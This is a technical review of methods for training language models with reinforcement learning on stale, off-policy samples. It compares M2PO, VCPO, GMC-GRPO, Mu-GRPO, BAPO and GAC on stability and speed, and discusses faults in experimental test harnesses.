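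Other groups have since retested M2PO in papers including *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026). M2PO collapsed at a maximum lag of 12 in Huang and colleagues' system.

### Effective sample size

Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO) gives each whole response one importance weight. This also corrects for the preceding text, which M2PO's token ratios don't, but it makes extreme weights more likely. To measure how much extreme weights have degraded a batch, Huang and colleagues use the effective sample size (ESS), as Piché and colleagues did for PipelineRL. They don't divide it by the number of samples, so it equals $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$.

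If a batch has eight responses, seven with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 20, the weights add up to 27 and their squares to 407, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 27²/407, or about 1.8. The batch is about as informative as 1.8 fresh responses, because the response with a weight of 20 supplies 74% of the total weight.

In a run with Qwen2.5-7B on maths and a maximum lag of 10, the effective sample size (ESS) gradually fell and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the generating policy and the learner jumped, and reward and accuracy dropped sharply. The run collapsed even though the group had capped the importance weights at 8, which delayed collapse longer than any other clipping or masking rule they tried.

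VCPO responds by lowering the learning rate. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, and a common rule for Adam is to raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. VCPO applies this rule in reverse, using the ESS as the true size of the batch:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS}/N}{(\text{ESS}/N)_{\text{fresh}}}}$$

The denominator is a constant measured on fresh samples, and software differences can keep it below 1 even there. If it equals 1, the example batch gives √(1.8/8) = 0.47, so the learner takes a step slightly under half the usual size. A batch with equal weights gets the full step. VCPO calculates the ESS from the original weights but caps them at 8 in the update.

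A smaller step limits the damage from a bad batch, but the response with the largest weight still determines the direction of the update. The ESS also measures only how uneven the weights are. If all eight weights were 0.01, the ESS would be 8, its maximum, even though the current policy has become far less likely to write any of those responses.

Song and colleagues' results suggest the simpler alternative of lowering the learning rate η for the whole run. When Huang and colleagues cut it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, training became more stable, but it was slower and reached a lower accuracy than with VCPO. Lowering the rate only on unreliable batches slows learning less on the good ones.

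### The minimum-variance baseline

VCPO also changes the baseline, the number subtracted from each reward to get the advantage. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group. Huang and colleagues instead derive the baseline that makes the gradient least noisy. Write the contribution of one response as

$$G(b)=w\,(R-b)\,g,\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where R is the reward and b the baseline. The average of wg over old samples equals the average of g over fresh ones, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. The choice of b therefore doesn't affect the average gradient. Minimizing the variance then means minimizing the average squared length,

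$$E\left[w^2(R-b)^2\|g\|^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives $E[w^2(R-b)\|g\|^2]=0$, and so

$$b^*=\frac{E\left[w^2\|g\|^2R\right]}{E\left[w^2\|g\|^2\right]}$$

The best baseline is an average reward in which responses with large weights and large gradients count most. Suppose that in the batch of eight, the response with weight 20 is correct, two of the others are correct, and all the gradients have the same length. With the ordinary average reward of 0.375 as the baseline, the update multiplies the gradient of the response with weight 20 by 20 × (1 − 0.375) = 12.5. The best baseline is 402/407, or about 0.988, which reduces that factor to about 0.25. The factor for each wrong response is about −0.99, so the update now comes mainly from the five wrong responses.

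This derivation assumes uncapped weights. With a cap at 8, the average of wg is no longer exactly zero, so the choice of baseline can shift the average update. Estimating the baseline from the same responses it is applied to adds another small bias.

The formula needs the length of each response's gradient, which would normally require a second backward pass and double the computation. VCPO avoids this by computing two sums in a single pass, one of $w_iR_ig_i$ and one of $w_ig_i$, then subtracting b* times the second from the first. In a test with the 7B model, this lengthened each step by 19% and used 14% more memory.

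### VCPO's results and time savings

Huang and colleagues changed the model's weights in mid-response, as PipelineRL does, and limited the lag. Each batch therefore mixed samples of different ages up to that limit, whereas all of M2PO's samples were at least 256 updates old. All three tests below used Qwen2.5-7B. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In the last row, the model could call tools up to five times while solving competition problems.

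| Task | Maximum lag | Accuracy, synchronous and VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous and VCPO | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% and 41.9% | 143.2 and 89.6 | 1.60 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% and 71.6% | 134.4 and 92.8 | 1.45 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% and 27.8% | 420.2 and 168.9 | 2.49 |

VCPO shows no clear loss of accuracy on any task. Its 2.5x speed-up on tool use compares 220 asynchronous steps with 300 synchronous ones. Per step, the asynchronous run was 1.8 times as fast, and the rest of the gain came from stopping earlier. The MATH-500 and Countdown runs split their eight GPUs evenly between generation and training. If the synchronous runs used the same split, half their GPUs were always idle, which makes the speed-up look larger.

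In a separate test, training remained stable with maximum lags up to 128 and matched the synchronous run. Huang and colleagues call this a stress test because the time savings had already levelled off by a lag of 10. Tolerating longer lags would help only where samples arrive very late for other reasons.

In another comparison on GSM8K, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a maximum lag of 12, most of the methods tested against VCPO collapsed. However, these runs used A6000 GPUs, on which the generator's and learner's probabilities differ more, and earlier work had found that this mismatch can cause collapse even without lag. The comparison therefore measures tolerance of lag and mismatch together.

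### Group-mass capping

In *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, He, Jin and colleagues (2026) start from the trade-off between bias and variance. They show that among weighting rules that control the size of the gradient equally well, lag affects their convergence bound only through the bias each rule introduces. They therefore look for a rule that removes as little importance weight as possible.

Their method, GMC-GRPO, averages the weights of all responses to the same prompt. If the average exceeds 1 + ε, it multiplies every weight in the group by the same factor to bring the average down to that limit. TIC-GRPO, an earlier method, instead drops each response whose weight is over the limit. The table shows the results of applying three rules to the same eight responses: GMC-GRPO and TIC-GRPO, both with their setting of ε = 0.28, and VCPO's cap.

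| Rule | Weight of the extreme response | Weight of each other response | Extreme response's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20 | 1 | 74% |
| VCPO's cap at 8 | 8 | 1 | 53% |
| TIC-GRPO | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| GMC-GRPO | 7.6 | 0.38 | 74% |

GMC-GRPO keeps a group with an extreme response from dominating the batch, but it preserves the direction of the group's gradient, so the extreme response still dominates within its group. TIC-GRPO removes the extreme response, which makes updates steadier but means that training ignores a response the current policy now writes often.

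For plain gradient steps, He and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient after n updates is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{\eta n}+\eta\,(1+\epsilon)+c\,\eta^4\,\overline{k^4}$$

where $\overline{k^4}$ is the average fourth power of the lag, and c is $(1+\epsilon)^3$ divided by the square of $\ln(1+2\epsilon)$. A small gradient means that training has settled, though possibly at a policy that isn't the best one. The last term depends on η⁴k⁴, so doubling every lag and halving η leaves it unchanged. This is the same trade-off that Song and colleagues found in their sweep, but the bound doesn't predict a sudden collapse. For TIC-GRPO, the last term is about 250 times larger at ε = 0.28. These are upper limits, and the experiments used a form of Adam, so the difference in practice could be much smaller.

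It was smaller. The table shows the MATH-500 accuracy (in per cent) of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after 800 updates with a fixed lag.

| Lag k | GRPO | TIC-GRPO | GMC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| 32 | 45.2 | 61.7 | 60.8 |
| 64 | 40.9 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| 128 | 35.3 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| 256 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 48.3 |
| 512 | 30.2 | 38.2 | 42.0 |

In the zero-lag row, the learner made four updates per batch, so the actual lag ran from 0 to 3. GMC-GRPO beats TIC-GRPO only at lags of 128 and more, by 2 to 4 points. It still loses almost 15 points at a lag of 256, where M2PO appeared to lose nothing. The length of the runs probably explains much of this difference. At a lag of 256, nearly a third of an 800-update run trains on samples from the starting model, compared with about 6% of M2PO's 4,000 updates. Long lags delay learning even when they do no lasting harm, and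 the delay takes up a larger share of a short run.

He and colleagues also simulated a system in which longer responses arrive later, with mean lags of about 140 to 160 updates. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, VCPO scored 38.8% on the 1.7B model, 33.6% on a 4B model and 43.6% on an 8B model, while GMC-GRPO scored 41.5%, 56.2% and 59.6%. VCPO's reduced learning rate may have lowered its scores in runs of only 800 updates, but the group didn't test this. In a separate comparison, A-3PO, the approximation to AReaL's loss, beat GMC-GRPO on the smallest model with 45.3% but collapsed on the largest after about 430 updates.

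## Finding the updates that cause collapse, and checking the comparisons

M2PO, VCPO and GMC-GRPO limit extreme weights wherever they occur. Two other methods target the updates that seem to cause collapse. Mu-GRPO drops bad responses that the current model has become very unlikely to write, and on four of five models it trained for 1,024 updates between refreshes without losing accuracy. GAC shrinks the part of each gradient that repeats the previous one, and at a lag of 16 updates it nearly matched training on fresh samples. In GAC's experiments, M2PO lost 2 to 5 points at that lag, although the M2PO paper reported almost no loss at a lag of 256. The published settings don't explain the conflict. One researcher checked his own test code and found that small faults can reverse such a ranking.

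### Two clipping ranges

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, from a group at Rice University, introduced Mu-GRPO in May 2026. The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at s = 1,024 with two clipping ranges. With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, the clip removed a growing share of tokens and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the clip removed very few tokens, and accuracy rose quickly until the run collapsed partway through. Zheng and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they trained GRPO without a clip.

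With the wider range, a token from a good response stops contributing at 5 times its original probability instead of 1.2 times, but a token from a bad response never stops, because the ratio can't fall below 0. Training can therefore keep lowering the probability of the same bad responses for the whole interval. In the runs that collapsed, the average ratio of tokens from bad responses fell sharply, while in stable runs it stayed close to 1.

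### Damage after the unlikely token

The group called a token in a bad response a *trigger* if its probability had fallen below one ten-thousandth of its value at generation. They then repeated the run with the wide range, each time leaving a different part of those responses out of the update.

| Part left out | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
| The trigger tokens | Collapse |
| Later tokens that are not triggers themselves | Stable |
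| Everything after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole response | Stable |

The harmful tokens therefore come after a trigger and have ordinary ratios themselves. They are harmful because GRPO's per-token weights leave out a factor, the ratio for all the text before the token.

Suppose the old model began a wrong solution with a step to which it gave a probability of 0.2, and the current model gives that step a probability of 0.00001. The ratio is 0.00005. Given that step, the 500 tokens of algebra that follow may be about as likely as before, so their own ratios are near 1. Multiplying these by the opening step's ratio would give each token a weight of about 0.00005. GRPO leaves out that factor, so it pushes down the probability of all 500 tokens at nearly full strength, even though the current model almost never writes the step that leads to them. The same parameters also produce the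 algebra in correct solutions, which is probably how the damage spreads.

Leaving out only the triggers failed, as expected, because a token with a ratio below 0.0001 already has almost no weight. Leaving out the later tokens was enough, which is more informative. The group did not try removing the same number of random tokens from bad responses, so part of the benefit could come from training less on bad responses.

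They also prove that keeping these later tokens can make the mismatch between the two models' opening text arbitrarily large, by one measure of divergence. The argument doesn't depend on the sign of the advantage, so it also applies to good responses, which Mu-GRPO leaves alone. The sign may matter in practice because a probability can't rise above 1, but its logarithm can fall without limit.

### Dropping the response

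Mu-GRPO keeps the clipping range of 0 to 5 and gives no weight to any bad response that contains a trigger. It checks for triggers at every update, using the probabilities the generator recorded. Dropping the whole response is simpler than dropping only the later tokens, and the two scored within 0.1 points of each other on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On average, the rule removed 0.2% to 4% of tokens, depending on the model. Most of the removal happened in the first interval, when the rule removed 15% of tokens on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

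The main runs lasted 4,096 updates at η = 10⁻⁶, so the generator received new weights only a few times. Each update used 8 responses to each of 32 maths problems. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five sets of competition problems. "R1-distilled" is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

| Model | GRPO, s = 4 | GRPO, s = 1,024 | M2PO, s = 1,024 | Mu-GRPO, s = 1,024 | Hours, GRPO at s = 4 and Mu-GRPO |
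|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 22.7 and 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 and 18.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 29.5 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 20.5 and 12.4 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 50.3 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 48.2 | 58.2 and 25.9 |
| R1-distilled 7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 61.9 and 51.3 |

Mu-GRPO recovers most or all of what ordinary GRPO loses at the long interval. Its leads over GRPO at s = 4 are mostly under a point, and the group used the test problems to pick each run's best checkpoint, so it is fairer to say that Mu-GRPO shows no measurable loss than that it is better. On the 8B model it lost 2 points.

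The abstract claims a speed-up of around 2, but total training time fell by a factor of 1.53 on average, and by 1.35 on the four models that kept their accuracy. The largest gain, 2.25, came on the model that lost accuracy. Less frequent refreshing may not be the main reason for these gains. M2PO refreshed just as rarely but took about as long on average as GRPO at s = 4. On the 8B model, M2PO spent 23 hours generating text and Mu-GRPO spent 8, although both generated the same number of responses. Most likely, Mu-GRPO's responses were shorter, which would make both generation and training faster.

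On programming problems, Mu-GRPO scored 38.6% against GRPO's 39.3% and finished in 45.7 hours instead of 98.9. The group also ran both methods asynchronously on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with two GPUs generating and two training. GRPO, limited to a lag of 4, took 22.3 hours, and its learner spent 24% of the time waiting for samples. Mu-GRPO, limited to a lag of 1,024, took 17.4 hours with almost no waiting and reached about the same accuracy. Its limit is a poor guide to how old its samples were, because the generators in both runs received new weights every 4 updates.

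Some refreshing still helped. With 4,096 updates in every run, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.3% at s = 512, 48.0% at s = 1,024, 46.1% at s = 2,048, and 45.7% with no refresh. Even the fully offline run, with no refresh, beat ordinary GRPO at s = 1,024, which suggests that the loss matters more here than a few extra refreshes.

*BAPO* also attributes collapse to bad responses. In its GRPO runs, bad responses contributed most of the tokens and most of the loss, partly because the model writes more on problems it fails. Raising only the upper clipping limit improved results. Lowering the lower limit, which lets training reduce the probability of bad tokens further, made results worse and entropy fall faster. BAPO therefore resets both limits for each update. It starts them at 0.6 and 1.2 and raises them in small steps, to at most 0.9 and 3, until good responses contribute at least 40% of the loss.

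Raising the lower limit makes BAPO stop updating sooner on tokens from bad responses, but it still clips each token based on that token's own ratio, so it would keep many of the later tokens that Mu-GRPO removes. On two years of AIME problems, BAPO averaged 66.7% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 64.2% for GRPO, and 83.5% with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 81.7%. In a separate test, it also beat GRPO at each sample age.

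### Shrinking the repeated part of the gradient

*GAC* (March 2026) ignores individual tokens and works on the gradient of the whole batch. The method, Gradient Alignment Control, takes the paper's warning sign of collapse, the cosine similarity $c_t$ between successive gradients, and acts on its size at each update:

1. If it is 0.05 or less, the learner uses the gradient as it is.
2. If it is between 0.05 and 0.3, the learner shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one.
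3. If it is 0.3 or more, the learner skips the update.

In the middle range, with u the direction of the previous gradient, the new gradient is

$$g'_t=\frac{0.05}{|c_t|}\,(g_t\cdot u)\,u+\big(g_t-(g_t\cdot u)\,u\big)$$

If a gradient has length 1 and its cosine with the previous gradient is 0.2, GAC cuts the component along the previous gradient from 0.2 to 0.05 and leaves the perpendicular component, of length 0.98, unchanged. This shortens the whole gradient by only 2%, but removes three quarters of the component that could add up from one update to the next.

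The lower threshold comes from synchronous training, where 83% to 99% of updates stayed within 0.05, depending on the model, and none exceeded 0.13. The method requires storing the previous gradient and computing a few extra sums, but it doesn't require another pass through the model.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on seven sets of maths problems. All methods after the first column trained at a lag of k = 16, written as s = 16 in the paper.

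| Model | GRPO, fresh samples | GRPO | M2PO | BAPO | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 22.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.9 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.4 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.8 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 49.3 | 53.7 |

GAC comes within half a point of fresh training on every model. At a lag of k = 32, ordinary GRPO collapsed while GAC's training reward rose steadily, but the paper gives no test scores for that lag. It doesn't report training times either.

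The result depends somewhat on the thresholds. On OlympiadBench, one of the seven test sets, the 1.7B model scored between 24.9% and 27.1% across nine nearby pairs of thresholds. Ordinary GRPO scored 23.4% when trained on old samples and 27.1% when trained on fresh ones, so the worst pair lost more than half of GAC's possible gain, although the researchers call the result robust.

It is less clear why GAC works. In the paper's convergence bound, agreement between the distortion from old samples and the previous gradient has a minus sign, so by itself it tightens the bound. The harm comes from the size of the distortion, and the researchers assume that agreement makes the distortion grow. GAC also changes the gradient before Adam rescales it weight by weight. If Song and colleagues are right that weights with tiny gradients can drift without raising the cosine, GAC would miss that drift. Judging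 by the scores, any such drift probably mattered little in these runs.

### The disagreement over M2PO

*BAPO* reports gains over GRPO on equally old samples, and GAC's table also shows these gains on all four models. The results for M2PO conflict. The next table shows how far M2PO's average score was above or below that of GRPO on fresh or nearly fresh samples in three groups' experiments.

| Experiment | Lag k of M2PO's samples | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
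|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2PO's developers | 256–259 | +0.1 | +3.6 | +1.5 |
| *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* | 0–1,023 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| *GAC* | 16 | −2.1 | −5.3 | −4.0 |

M2PO did worst in the experiment where its samples were freshest on average. The learning rate can't be the reason, because all three groups used 10⁻⁶. The definition of lag can't be the reason either, because GAC's samples were far fresher than those in M2PO's own test, whether they were always 16 updates old or up to 16. The choice of model explains little, since all three experiments included the same Llama model and the order is the same for that model.

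Batch size explains part of the difference. *GAC* lists 256 prompts per batch with 8 responses each, eight times as many as in the Mu-GRPO experiments. The larger batch reduces gradient noise, which lets Adam move the policy further per update, by a factor of about the square root of eight if noise dominates the gradient. Sixteen of GAC's updates would then move the model about as far as 45 updates in the Mu-GRPO experiments, still far fewer than several hundred.

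Sampling also differs. GAC's settings list a temperature of 0.6 and restrict each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, while the Mu-GRPO runs sampled from the model's unaltered distribution. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.6 changes these to about 0.975 and 0.025, and the 95% rule then excludes the less likely token. Importance weights cannot correct for responses that the generator never produces. GRPO trained well under GAC's settings when samples were fresh, so these settings could explain the conflict only if they make lag more harmful, which nobody has tested.

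The scores may also come from different points in training. M2PO's developers and the Rice group both reported the best checkpoint of each run, but *GAC* doesn't state a rule for choosing checkpoints. M2PO's reward and accuracy fluctuated severely in *GAC*'s runs, so a score from the end of training could be well below the best.

Each group had a reason to make its own method look good, and a rival's method rarely gets as much tuning. The Rice group's figures for M2PO are therefore the most persuasive of the three, because the group was testing a competitor's method and still found it within 1.4 points of GRPO at s = 4, or ahead of it. M2PO tolerates very old samples in some set-ups but fails in others, such as Huang and colleagues' system, where it collapsed at a maximum lag of 12.

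A July 2026 study, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports GAC's finding that a lag of about 16 hurts ordinary GRPO. The study trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch of responses, which raised the highest lag from 3 to 15. The learning rate and the 2,048 responses per update stayed fixed. As the lag rose, accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 fell for GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. The study didn't test M2PO, so it doesn't show whether M2PO recovers the lost accuracy.

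Their method, Selective Importance Sampling, scored higher than all three at every setting, but its scores also fell as samples aged. It accepts each token with probability ρ/M, where M is the largest ratio among the old model's likeliest tokens. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected ones keep their ratio. Li and colleagues prove that accepted tokens follow the current model's distribution, apart from error caused by the rare tokens outside that list, and conclude that the change in weights adds no bias.

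That conclusion does not account for the rejected tokens. They no longer follow the old model's distribution, so their ordinary ratios are wrong. Suppose the old model gives two tokens 50% each and the current model gives them 80% and 20%. The method always accepts the first and accepts the second a quarter of the time. Counting both accepted and rejected tokens, the first gets 65% of the total weight instead of 80%. The method is therefore only a partial correction, which may be why it is stable.

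### Faults in the test code

Comparisons like these also depend on the harness, the code that delays the generator, configures each run, chooses the data and calculates the loss. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, October 2026) shows how much can go wrong in that code. Pan had compared his own method, SAN, with truncated importance sampling and with GRPO under PPO's clip. SAN gives less weight to tokens whose surprisal under the learner is above the response's average, and it needs no probabilities from the generator. It performed best in both of his systems, one built on verl and the other a small program for a single GPU. He then checked the scripts and logs line by line and found four faults.

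The most serious problem concerned the importance ratio. In Pan's runs, the learner recomputed the old probabilities just before each update instead of using the ones the generator had recorded. With one update per batch, every ratio was therefore 1 and clipping never took effect, however old the samples were. At s = 96 and η = 2 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at about 74% and ended between 10% and 28%. No clipped tokens appeared in the logs, while the divergence between generator and learner grew ten-thousandfold. When Pan used truncated importance sampling, which uses the generator's recorded probabilities, the runs ended at 76% to 79%, level with a variant of SAN.

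A mistake in the launch script had also overwritten the random seed, but only for importance sampling, so its three runs all used the same ordering of the data while SAN's three runs used different ones. With the seeds restored, the lead of SAN and its variants at s = 64 shrank to an average of 0.9 points, and importance sampling won on one of the three orderings.

The third fault was in how the single-GPU program imitated lag. It was meant to train on batches 32 updates old, but no such batches exist at the start of a run. The program used the first batch for each of the first 33 updates, so those updates all trained on the same 48 responses. The recorded age of the data still matched the plan. Every run with importance sampling fell to a reward of zero, though only after update 50, long after the repetition had ended. When Pan generated 33 separate batches before training began, the reward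 reached 0.70. SAN learned well either way, so the fault had made an ordinary baseline appear to fail. Any experiment that imitates a long lag has to supply these early batches somehow, so the number of distinct batches is worth reporting.

The last fault did not change the numbers, but it changed how they should be interpreted. Two variants of SAN divided the loss by a different quantity than their descriptions stated, so a comparison meant to isolate one component changed two.

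Pan recommends a check for each fault. Experimenters should log the ratio to the generator's recorded probabilities, print the settings that each run actually used, count the distinct training batches, and test the loss code against its equation on a fixed input. For the comparison as a whole, he recommends finding the range in which each baseline is stable, comparing methods seed by seed, and checking every claim against the code and logs. Run length also needs checking, because at s = 64 uncorrected GRPO looked stable over 100 updates, but in a 300-update run it peaked at 82% and ended at 72%.

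After the corrections, SAN kept a lead of 7 to 10 points in the single-GPU program but had none on verl. The two systems differ in learning rate, batch size, KL penalty, pattern of lag and generation software, and Pan doesn't know which of these caused the different results. All the corrected runs used one 1.5-billion-parameter model on school-level maths, so they are better evidence about faulty comparisons than about SAN.

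These checks matter for the M2PO dispute. According to Pan, the M2PO and Mu-GRPO studies and Song and colleagues' study of collapse all take the ratio to the generator's probabilities. Pan did not examine *GAC*. Its equations define the ratio correctly, but its experiments ran on verl, where a setting determines which probabilities the code uses. If its runs recomputed the probabilities and made one update per batch, every ratio would have been 1. Neither GRPO's clip nor M2PO's filter would then have removed any tokens, and the two methods would have been identical apart from chance. In *GAC*'s table, M2PO leads GRPO by 0.7 to 2.7 points on the four models. Gaps that small could be due to chance or to a modest real benefit. The share of tokens that each method removed during those runs would show whether the methods were in fact identical.
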